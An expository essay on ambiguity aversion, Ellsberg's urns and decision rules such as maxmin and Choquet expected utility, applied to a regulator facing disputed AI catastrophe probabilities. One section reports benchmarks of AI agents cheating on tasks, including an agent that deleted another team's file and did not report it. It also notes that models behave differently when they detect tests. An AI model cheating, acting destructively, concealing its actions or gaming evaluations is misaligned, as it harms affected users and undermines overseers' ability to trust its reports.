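# Ambiguity Aversion and the Regulation of AI Risks Without Agreed Probabilities

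## Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's experiments

A regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. One expert puts the chance that the model will cause a disaster at 1 in 1,000. Another expert, with the same evidence, puts it at 80 in 1,000, and there is no accepted way to settle who is right. Decision theorists call a situation ambiguous when people can list the possible outcomes but do not know, or do not agree on, their probabilities. Most people prefer a bet with known odds to an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds, and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

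Ambiguity aversion matters for AI regulation because experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so regulators often have to act without an agreed probability. An official who dislikes ambiguity may choose differently from one who averages the estimates, and economists and philosophers still argue about whether that is rational. The debate starts from Ellsberg's two 1961 thought experiments about drawing coloured balls from urns, which draw on an older distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty.

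### What people know when they face a danger

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) separated three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. The chance that a building will burn can't be calculated, but an insurer can count how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate, because the decision is too unlike any other to belong to a useful class of cases.

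Knight used "risk" for cases where the probabilities can be measured and "uncertainty" for the rest. Champagne makers, for example, face a risk when they lose a fairly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat the breakages as a fixed cost and add them to the price. This kind of averaging doesn't help with a decision made only once, and releasing an AI model more capable than any before it looks more like that kind of decision.

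The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg introduced the term "ambiguity" in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, and many economists now use it for roughly what Knight meant by uncertainty. *Decision Theory*, a survey article, records a narrower sense in which ambiguity covers only cases where a person can assign probabilities to some states of the world and not to others. In the broader sense, risk is uncertainty with known or agreed probabilities, and ambiguity is uncertainty without them. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, illustrates the contrast with roulette. A gambler at a fair wheel cannot tell where the ball will land but knows how often each number will come up in the long run. A gambler facing ten doors, each hiding a wheel with different odds, does not know which game is on offer.

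In both of those cases the gambler can list the numbers on the wheel, but sometimes people cannot list the possible outcomes. Knight allowed for "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Randall, in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, similarly separates Knightian uncertainty, in which someone can specify every possible outcome but not the probabilities, from "unknown unknowns", in which they have failed to identify some of the possibilities. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect other names for the idea, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unawareness" and "state space uncertainty", and Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, write of limited awareness. A plainer term is unlisted outcomes. If a regulator's list of harms includes cyberattacks and weapons design, and the model does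 a kind of damage that nobody listed, then there was never a probability to dispute. Most of the theory of ambiguity concerns listed outcomes and needs further assumptions to apply to unlisted ones.

Ambiguity can arise in two ways. A single expert may give an imprecise estimate, such as "somewhere between 0.1 and 8 per cent", or two experts may each give a definite but different figure, as they did to the regulator above. The imprecise expert regards 4 per cent as quite possible, whereas neither of the two definite experts believes it. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti treated this second source, expert conflict, as a separate kind of uncertainty. Their experiments included an urn whose contents two experts described differently. Ellsberg had already noticed that conflict can leave people unsure even when they have plenty of information, so collecting more information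 may not help.

Either way, the regulator is left with the set of probabilities that still seem possible. For the imprecise expert, this set is the whole range from 0.1 to 8 per cent, while for the two definite experts it might contain only the two end points.

### Subjective expected utility

The standard theory of choice has a simple way of dealing with such a set, which is to replace it with one number. The theory is called subjective expected utility, and the statistician Leonard Savage set out its axioms in 1954. Collins, in *Subjective expected utility theory*, writes it as a weighted sum. For an option *X* with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

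E[U(X)] = π(x₁)u(x₁) + π(x₂)u(x₂) + … + π(xₙ)u(xₙ)

Here u(x₁) is the utility of the first outcome, a number for how good or bad it is, and π(x₁) is the decision-maker's own probability that it will happen. The decision-maker multiplies each utility by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The probabilities are "subjective" because they are degrees of belief, which need not come from dice or statistics. Two sensible people may hold different ones.

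Suppose, with invented numbers, that permitting the model has a utility of 100 if all goes well and −900 if it causes the disaster. Restricting it to a form that cannot cause the disaster has a certain utility of 50. (This example omits, for now, the option of delaying the decision.) If the regulator trusts the two experts equally, the probability of disaster is the average of 0.001 and 0.08, or 0.0405. The expected utility of permitting is then 0.9595 × 100 + 0.0405 × (−900) = 59.5. This exceeds 50, so the regulator permits the model. The answer changes only if the probability rises above 0.05, which would require giving the more worried expert over 62 per cent of the weight. Once the regulator has settled on 0.0405, the experts' disagreement no longer affects the decision.

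As Berger and Bosetti note, this has remained the standard approach to ambiguity in policy design. It also seems to do away with Knight's distinction, because if people have a personal probability for everything, all uncertainty is risk.

The usual way to test whether people assign probabilities to uncertain events is to watch how they bet. If someone is offered the same prize on either of two events, the one they pick is presumably the one they think more likely. Ellsberg illustrates this with two cricket captains who roll a die to decide who bats first, Australia if it shows a one and England otherwise. Anyone offered $10 for naming the side that bats first will bet on England. If the captains toss a coin instead, most people will not care which side they bet on. Ellsberg says it would be hasty to conclude from this that they give each side a probability of one half. Someone who thinks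 only about the worst possible payoff would also be indifferent, since both bets can pay nothing, and need not have any probabilities in mind. The observer therefore has to compare several choices and see whether one set of probabilities fits them all.

### Two urns

Ellsberg's first thought experiment uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion you don't know. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on, and nothing otherwise.

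Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. They do mind which urn they draw from. Asked to bet on red, they would rather draw from Urn II, and asked to bet on black, they would again rather draw from Urn II. Each answer seems natural, but no probabilities are consistent with both:

1. Preferring Urn II for red means that P(red in II) > P(red in I).
2. Preferring Urn II for black means that P(black in II) > P(black in I).
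3. Adding these gives P(red in II) + P(black in II) > P(red in I) + P(black in I).
4. Each urn contains only red and black balls, so both sums equal 1, and line 3 would require 1 to be greater than 1.

A minority prefer Urn I for both colours. They are ambiguity-seeking, and they run into the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

Forty years earlier, Knight had imagined nearly the same case, in which one man knows only that an urn contains red and black balls and another knows how many there are of each. Knight thought that if the ignorant man had to bet, he would have to act as if the chances were equal. The answers Ellsberg collected contradict this. Many people still chose Urn II for red when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they were willing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for known odds, and were not just breaking a tie. First seeing a small sample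 from Urn I, with equal numbers of red and black, made people less reluctant to use it but did not remove the pattern.

This evidence was informal. Ellsberg described it as coming from many responses "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions" and published no counts, though he could cite an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that gave similar results. However common or rare these choices are, no single probability for red in Urn I is consistent with them.

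### Three colours in one urn

The second thought experiment needs only one urn, and it shows more exactly what goes wrong. The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and there are four bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) | Number of winning balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
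| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

Ellsberg first asks people to choose between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". People very often choose "red" and then "black or yellow", in each case the bet with a known number of winning balls.

Again, suppose that the person does have probabilities for the three colours:

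1. Choosing "red" over "black" means that P(red) > P(black).
2. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. P(yellow) is on both sides of line 2. Taking it away leaves P(black) > P(red).
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other.

To prefer "red" to "black", the person must expect fewer than 30 black balls. To prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", the person must expect more than 30, because the first bet has 60 winning balls and the second has 90 minus the number of black ones. Changing the utilities does not remove this contradiction. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so for anyone who prefers $100 to nothing, expected utility favours the bet with the higher probability of winning.

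### The sure-thing principle

These choices violate the sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* summarises it as ignoring, when comparing two acts, the states of the world in which they have identical consequences. In the three-colour urn, that state is drawing a yellow ball, since "red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. If you cross out the yellow column of the table, both choices are between winning on red and winning on black. Someone who picks "red" the first time should therefore pick "red or yellow" the second time.

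The axiom seems reasonable at first. If a friend looked at the ball before you chose and told you it was yellow, you would have no reason to care which bet you held, because both pay the same. If your friend told you it was not yellow, you would be choosing between red and black, and you have already said that you prefer red. You would not want to switch to black in either case, so it seems odd to switch when you don't know which is true.

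People who do switch have noticed something about the yellow balls that this argument leaves out. Nobody knows how many black balls there are or how many yellow ones, but together they make 60. Paying out on yellow as well as black therefore turns a bet with unknown odds into a bet with known odds. Paying out on yellow as well as red does the reverse. The payment on yellow is the same for both bets, but it changes what a person knows about each of them. (The two-urn choices break either the sure-thing principle or a more basic axiom, that a person can rank all the available bets in a consistent order.)

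Ellsberg let people reconsider once they had seen the conflict with Savage's axioms. Some, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said that they would. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Others saw the contradiction and stood by their choices, and at the time of writing Ellsberg counted Savage among them. Because Savage had formulated the axioms himself, this pattern is hard to attribute to carelessness.

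### Risk aversion, loss aversion and pessimism

In everyday decisions, ambiguity aversion is hard to tell apart from several other attitudes that make people cautious, but Ellsberg's urns help to separate them.

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread-out outcomes when the odds are known. A risk-averse person takes $45 for certain over a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, although the toss is worth $50 on average. Knight observed something similar in people who refuse a small chance of a large loss even when the odds are in their favour. Subjective expected utility can explain this by giving the second $50 less utility than the first. It cannot explain the urn choices this way, because all those bets have the same two prizes.

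Loss aversion means minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, so it depends on where a person starts. A loss-averse person with $1,000 might turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100. If the same person had $900 and could choose between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $210 or nothing, they might take the toss. Both choices lead to the same final amounts, $1,000 for certain or an even chance of $1,110 or $900, but the toss feels like a possible loss only in the first. None of Ellsberg's bets can lose money, so loss aversion in this plain sense does not explain the results.

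Pessimism is a matter of belief. A pessimist about black balls might expect only 10 of them, and would bet on red. But that leaves 50 yellow balls, so the pessimist would expect "red or yellow" to have 80 winning balls and would choose it over "black or yellow", which has 60. These choices are consistent with the sure-thing principle. To produce Ellsberg's pattern, a pessimist would have to expect few black balls when betting on black and then few yellow ones when betting on "red or yellow", as if the urn's contents changed to the bettor's disadvantage. The choices alone cannot rule this out. Ellsberg rejected it because people explained that they did not expect the worst, but wanted some protection against it because they knew so little. He called this "conservatism, not pessimism".

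The same attitude could affect the regulator's decision when experts disagree. In one case, both experts put the chance of disaster at 4.05 per cent. In another, one puts it at 0.1 per cent and the other at 8 per cent. If the regulator trusts the experts equally, permitting the model has an expected utility of 59.5 in both cases, and a regulator who follows the standard theory permits it both times. An ambiguity-averse regulator may permit the model when the experts agree and restrict it when they disagree, even though the benefits, the harm and the average estimate are the same.

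## How far experts disagree about AI risks

In the licensing example, the worried expert's estimate of the probability of disaster is 80 times the optimistic expert's. People who study AI for a living can disagree by as much, though often partly because they are answering different questions.

### Recent estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. One question was how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per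 cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent.

Experts gave much lower figures for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median answers were:

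| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The choice of world changes the figure for 2030 more than twelvefold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, regards both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration as plausible. A regulator who wants one probability of catastrophe therefore first needs a probability for each world, and there are no agreed figures for those either.

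A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts who knew about it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

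Assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, the experts gave an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. Weapons and cyberattacks came next, at 21.0 per cent. With cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12 per cent.

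The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 21.5 per cent figure runs from 16.9 to 26.4. This interval measures how much the average might move with a different sample of experts, not how much they disagreed. Surveying a thousand more experts would narrow it even if they disagreed just as much. A rough estimate of the disagreement can be calculated from the interval, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of respondents, which was between 34 and 163 for each risk, gives a standard deviation of 14 to 31 points, so individual answers typically lay far from the average.

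Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" about catastrophic outcomes, although their median expectations of harm are similar. Experts disagreed less about cybercrime, where estimates can be based on past cases, than about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, which have no such record. These four are the clearest examples of AI risks without agreed probabilities.

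### Different questions, different answers

The Delphi study gives a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, while the panel gives 1 per cent at most. Most of this difference comes from the definitions. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, whereas the panel's question requires roughly 800 million deaths.

Some of the difference remains when the events are more alike. The panel's median expert thought that an AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion, if it happens by 2050, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying this by 62 per cent gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, by an earlier date and with a threshold of a million deaths rather than 50. This may be partly because they could also count harm to democracy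 or privacy, and because a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually worried, because some volunteered and all rated only risks in their own field.

Small changes in wording matter too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the institute's panel, points out that experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress in 2030, but the institute presented the result as the probability that progress would be rapid. Someone who was sure 2030 would be a borderline case, with 40 per cent of panellists calling progress rapid, could answer "40" without thinking that rapid progress had a 40 per cent chance. The institute later corrected its wording.

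### Whether debate narrows the gap

Discussion ought to reduce disagreement that comes only from misread questions or missed arguments. The institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, 169 forecasters worked through four stages of prediction and discussion between June and October. Few changed their minds, and the median expert ended with a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.4 per cent for the median superforecaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

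The institute then tried a smaller debate between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. This narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold, still twice the gap in the licensing example.

Experts in the Delphi study also remained far apart after three rounds. Since they had seen one another's reasons and had two chances to correct misunderstandings, much of the remaining disagreement is probably real. Some of the disagreement is about how people would respond to danger. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less hopeful. This may help explain why superforecasters can be more worried than experts about an event that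 kills 50 people, yet were much less worried about extinction in the 2022 tournament.

### Disagreement and doubt

Experts can give widely different answers while each is sure of their own, or give the same answer with little confidence in it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement between experts from the uncertainty within each expert. Each made up roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. These shares cover all the questions together, so they may not hold for forecasts about catastrophes.

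An expert can also be uncertain without facing ambiguity. One who gives a one-in-four chance that reported cybercrime losses will reach $93 billion in 2031 has a definite probability in mind, like the odds on a fair roulette wheel. But a survey may require a definite figure even from experts who do not have one. In the Delphi study, the points for each risk had to add up to 100, so an expert who thought the chance of catastrophe was "somewhere between 0.1 and 8 per cent" had to choose a number. To detect ambiguity in one person's mind, researchers would need to ask for ranges of probabilities or offer bets like Ellsberg's. The distinction could matter because officials may respond differently to two confident experts who disagree than to one who is unsure.

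There is also no quick way to find out which experts are right. The institute published its first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament in September 2025, and these could cover only questions whose answers were known by then. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet, and a correct forecast of extinction never could be, because no one would survive to score it.

Even when a forecast can be checked against the outcome, the regulator may learn very little about which expert to trust. Suppose the regulator trusts the two experts equally, permits the model, and no disaster follows. The optimistic expert had given this result a probability of 0.999 and the worried expert had given it 0.92. By Bayes' rule, the worried expert's share of the regulator's trust falls only from 50 per cent to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.999), or about 48 per cent.

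### What tests can measure

Regulators would rely less on opinion if they had better data. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. There are many documented cases of fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content, but still little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Experts' views of the likelihood of AI systems escaping human control "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

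Some kinds of AI failure are much easier to count than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the scenarios. An agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

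These rates resemble the fire rates that Knight's insurer calculates by counting burned buildings, but each holds only for a particular set of tasks and way of counting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. One found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs, another in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, and Kouremetis's own in 37.1 per cent of passes. Bengio and colleagues also note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to what they do afterwards.

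Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This is plausible, and a regulator might reasonably trust a model less if it cheats. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, the regulator would also need several other numbers, including how many tasks the model will do and how often a single act of cheating leads to disaster.

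Suppose a model does a billion tasks and cheats on 0.8 per cent of them, or 8 million. The optimistic expert, who thinks one cheat in 8 billion leads to disaster, would put the chance of at least one disaster at about 0.1 per cent, while the worried expert, who thinks it is one in 100 million, would put it at about 8 per cent. The two experts can accept the same test result and still disagree as much as before, because no test has measured how often a cheat leads to disaster.

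### Estimating harms that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate harms without precedent. It divides catastrophes into three classes: those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has imagined, which correspond to unlisted outcomes. An analyst who looks only at past events leaves out the second class as well as the third, and may assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

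They model the procedure on an exercise that a US terrorism insurance programme sets for insurers. The exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind speed, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, repeatedly. In each round, a team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred. Finally, an agency combines and publishes the results.

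In simplified form, the combined estimate of the average yearly loss is:

L = λₒξₒ + λᵢξᵢ

Here λ is the number of events expected per year and ξ is the average loss from each. The subscript *o* stands for observed events and *i* for imagined ones. λₒ is the number of past events divided by the number of years. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both λᵢ and ξᵢ.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two AI disasters occurred in the past ten years and each cost $5 billion. Observed events then contribute 0.2 × 5 = $1 billion a year to expected losses. If the underwriters also expect an imagined $400 billion disaster once in 200 years, it adds 0.005 × 400 = $2 billion a year, for a total of $3 billion. An analyst who uses only past events estimates $1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who accounts for a fraction π of the imagined risk without using a formal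 procedure. This analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × $2 billion, which is $1.5 billion if π is a quarter. The analyst also underestimates how variable the losses are. The advantage of the formal procedure is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if other analysts gradually learn to imagine the same dangers.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters had expected the $400 billion disaster every 20 years, the analyst who used only past events would seem to be missing $20 billion a year, even if the disaster could never happen. Carpenter and colleagues accept that there is "no reality check" on an imagined event. They assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, making the total less precise without pushing it up or down. That would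 be fair if each underwriter erred independently, but people who read the same alarming story may all err in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also note that anxious writers and underwriters could exaggerate a danger enough for a regulator to delay or ban a technology.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, that the written record contains everything an underwriter needs, and that catastrophes of each type arrive at a constant average rate, whatever has happened before. Carpenter and colleagues defend the constant rate partly by arguing that a scheming AI system would avoid making its behaviour predictable. They let new types of risk begin at different times, but a constant rate still fits poorly if each new AI system is more capable than the last and makes an existing danger more likely.

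The estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Each new story adds one of them to the list, but nobody can tell how many are left, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have imagined many events may become overconfident about the rest. Once a harm is on the list, the underwriters may disagree about its probability as widely as the forecasters do about extinction. The regulator then knows about a danger that the list had lacked, but has a set of probabilities for it instead of one.

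## Models that choose by the worst plausible probability

So far the regulator in the licensing example could only permit the AI model or restrict it. Suppose the regulator can now also delay it, and that even the restricted model could cause a disaster, though a smaller one. The figures are again invented and are in billions of dollars. Permitting the model is worth 50 if all goes well and −950 if there is a disaster. If p is the chance of disaster, the expected value of permitting is 50(1 − p) − 950p, or 50 − 1,000p. Delay is the baseline, so it is worth 0 in either case.

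| Option | No disaster | Disaster | Expected value | p = 0.1% | p = 4.05% | p = 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | 50 | −950 | 50 − 1,000p | 49 | 9.5 | −30 |
| Restrict | 25 | −375 | 25 − 400p | 24.6 | 8.8 | −7 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One expert still puts p at 0.1 per cent and the other at 8 per cent. To separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, we assume that the regulator cares only about the expected outcome, in billions, when the odds are known.

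A regulator who follows subjective expected utility and trusts the experts equally uses the average of their probabilities, 4.05 per cent, and permits the model. Permitting is best if p is below about 4.2 per cent, restricting from there to 6.25 per cent, and delaying above that. Giving the worried expert 52 per cent of the weight instead of 50 would switch the decision to "restrict".

Economists have proposed several rules that use the whole set of probabilities instead of an average. Some weigh the rival estimates, limit regret or require unanimity. The rules below evaluate each option by its worst expected outcome under any probability in the set, or by something close to it.

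### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from Ellsberg's urns. A person who knows too little about an urn to settle on one probability may consider a set of them, and value each bet at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. In symbols, if C is the set and f is an option:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

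If the person thinks the unknown urn could hold anything from 30 to 70 red balls, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30, because there may be only 30 balls of that colour. The same bet on the urn with known contents is worth $50, so the person prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do.

In the licensing example, the worst expected values are −30 for permitting, −7 for restricting and 0 for delay, so a maxmin regulator delays. The optimistic expert has no influence on this choice, and the regulator would still delay if that expert's estimate were one in a million.

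The maxmin rule is less extreme than considering only the worst outcome. A regulator who considered only the worst outcome would compare −950, −375 and 0, and would never permit a model that had any chance of causing a disaster. A maxmin regulator would permit this model if the higher estimate were 4 per cent. The two rules are equivalent only when the set contains every probability up to 1.

Maxmin also differs from pessimism. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the regulator 1,000 billion if the disaster happens, for a premium of 45 billion. Taken alone, the policy is worth 1,000p − 45. A pessimist who believed the 8 per cent estimate would value it at 35 and buy it. A maxmin regulator would reject it, because the worst case for the policy is that disaster is unlikely, which makes its value 1 − 45 = −44. But permitting the model with insurance is worth 50 − 45 = 5 whatever p is, so the maxmin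 regulator permits the model and buys the policy. The regulator who averages the estimates permits the model without insurance, since 9.5 is more than 5.

This resembles the yellow balls in Ellsberg's second experiment, where an extra payment turned a bet with unknown odds into one with known odds. It is also why Gilboa and Schmeidler relax the independence axiom, which plays the role of the sure-thing principle in their version of the theory. Under that axiom, if you prefer f to g, you should also prefer a mixture of f and a third option h to the same mixture of g and h. A mixture is like a coin toss that gives you f or g on heads and h on tails. But h may hedge one option and not the other, as the insurance does.

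Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when h is constant, meaning that it has the same value whatever happens, like delay. A constant cannot hedge anything, and they think people can picture such mixtures more easily. They call this weaker axiom certainty-independence. They add another, uncertainty aversion, by which a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. In the unknown urn, a bet that pays on red after heads and on black after tails has an even chance of winning, however many red balls there are. (The axiom treats the coin as if it landed after the draw.)

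Their theorem applies to a person who ranks all options consistently, has no sudden jumps in preference, prefers options that are better in every state of the world, and satisfies the two axioms above. Such a person's choices follow maxmin for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. Conversely, anyone who follows maxmin satisfies the axioms. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one such set fits the choices.

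"Convex" here means that if 0.1 and 8 per cent are in the set, so is every probability between them. Including those probabilities doesn't change the regulator's choice, because each option's expected value is linear in p and so is lowest at one end of the range. A maxmin regulator therefore treats two experts who say 0.1 and 8 per cent the same as one who says "somewhere between 0.1 and 8 per cent". The rule cannot describe an official who dislikes conflict between experts more than imprecision, unless the official uses a different set in each case.

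A regulator using the rule has to supply the utilities and the set of estimates, but not their weights. This helps when nobody agrees on the weights, but it is also the rule's main weakness. If 99 experts said 0.1 per cent and one said 8 per cent, the average would be about 0.18 per cent, and permitting the model would be worth about 48 billion, but the maxmin regulator would still delay. That decision also depends on treating delay as safe. If delay had disputed dangers of its own, with a worst expected loss of more than 7 billion, the regulator would restrict the model instead.

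### Giving the best case some weight

A milder version takes both ends of the range into account. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much the worst case counts:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

With α = 1 this is maxmin, and with α = 0 the regulator looks only at the best case. In the licensing example, permitting is worth −30α + 49(1 − α), or 49 − 79α, and restricting is worth 24.6 − 31.6α. The regulator permits if α is below about 0.51, restricts if it is between 0.51 and about 0.78, and delays above that.

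Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, give axioms for this version. They keep certainty-independence but drop uncertainty aversion, so a person may seek ambiguity. They also require the person to be indifferent between two options that have the same lowest and highest expected values. Together, these axioms imply that the person always combines those two values as a weighted average with the same α.

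Their larger aim is to separate how much ambiguity people perceive from how they feel about it. They call f "unambiguously" better than g if a person prefers f to g however the two are mixed with other options, and they show that these preferences reveal a set of probabilities. Given that set, maxmin is the most ambiguity-averse attitude their framework allows. Some economists had doubted that maxmin was so extreme, because a person's set might already be narrow.

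The separation is hard to achieve in the licensing example, which has only two possible outcomes. A regulator with α = 0.62 who considers the whole range from 0.1 to 8 per cent in effect uses a probability of 0.62 × 8 + 0.38 × 0.1, or about 5.0 per cent, for options that do worse in a disaster. For the insurance policy, which does better in a disaster, the low estimate is the worst case, so the probability is 0.62 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 8, or about 3.1 per cent. A plain maxmin regulator with a range from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent would value every option the same way, so nobody could tell from their choices which regulator had taken the worried expert more seriously.

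A regulator using this version has to supply α as well as the set, and no survey of AI experts can provide it, because α represents an attitude to ambiguity and not an estimate of danger. The rule also ignores everything between the two ends of the set, so ninety-nine optimists and one worried expert produce the same answer as one optimist and ninety-nine worried experts. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019) have since proposed a more flexible family of rules, in which the belief used to value an option is the outcome of a game between two forces called Pessimism and Optimism. These rules can describe a person who avoids ambiguity in one setting and seeks it in another.

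### Choquet expected utility

Maxmin uses many probabilities, each of which obeys the usual laws. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) instead gives each event a single number, but these numbers need not add up as probabilities must. Someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn might give 0.4 to red, 0.4 to black and 1 to "red or black". The numbers for red and black add up to only 0.8, and the 0.2 shortfall reflects how little the person knows about the urn.

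A cautious regulator could give each event the lowest probability that either expert assigns to it. "No disaster" then has a weight of 0.92, from the worried expert, and "disaster" has a weight of 0.001, from the optimist. These add up to 0.921, which falls short of 1 by 0.079, the gap between the two experts' estimates.

An ordinary weighted sum would leave this missing part out of the calculation altogether. The rule therefore uses a different kind of sum, the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. The regulator ranks an option's outcomes, starts from the worst one, and adds each improvement multiplied by the weight of the event that brings it about. For outcomes ranked from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ, in events E₁ to Eₙ, and with v for the weights:

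V = xₙ + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) v(E₁ or … or Eₙ₋₁) + … + (x₁ − x₂) v(E₁)

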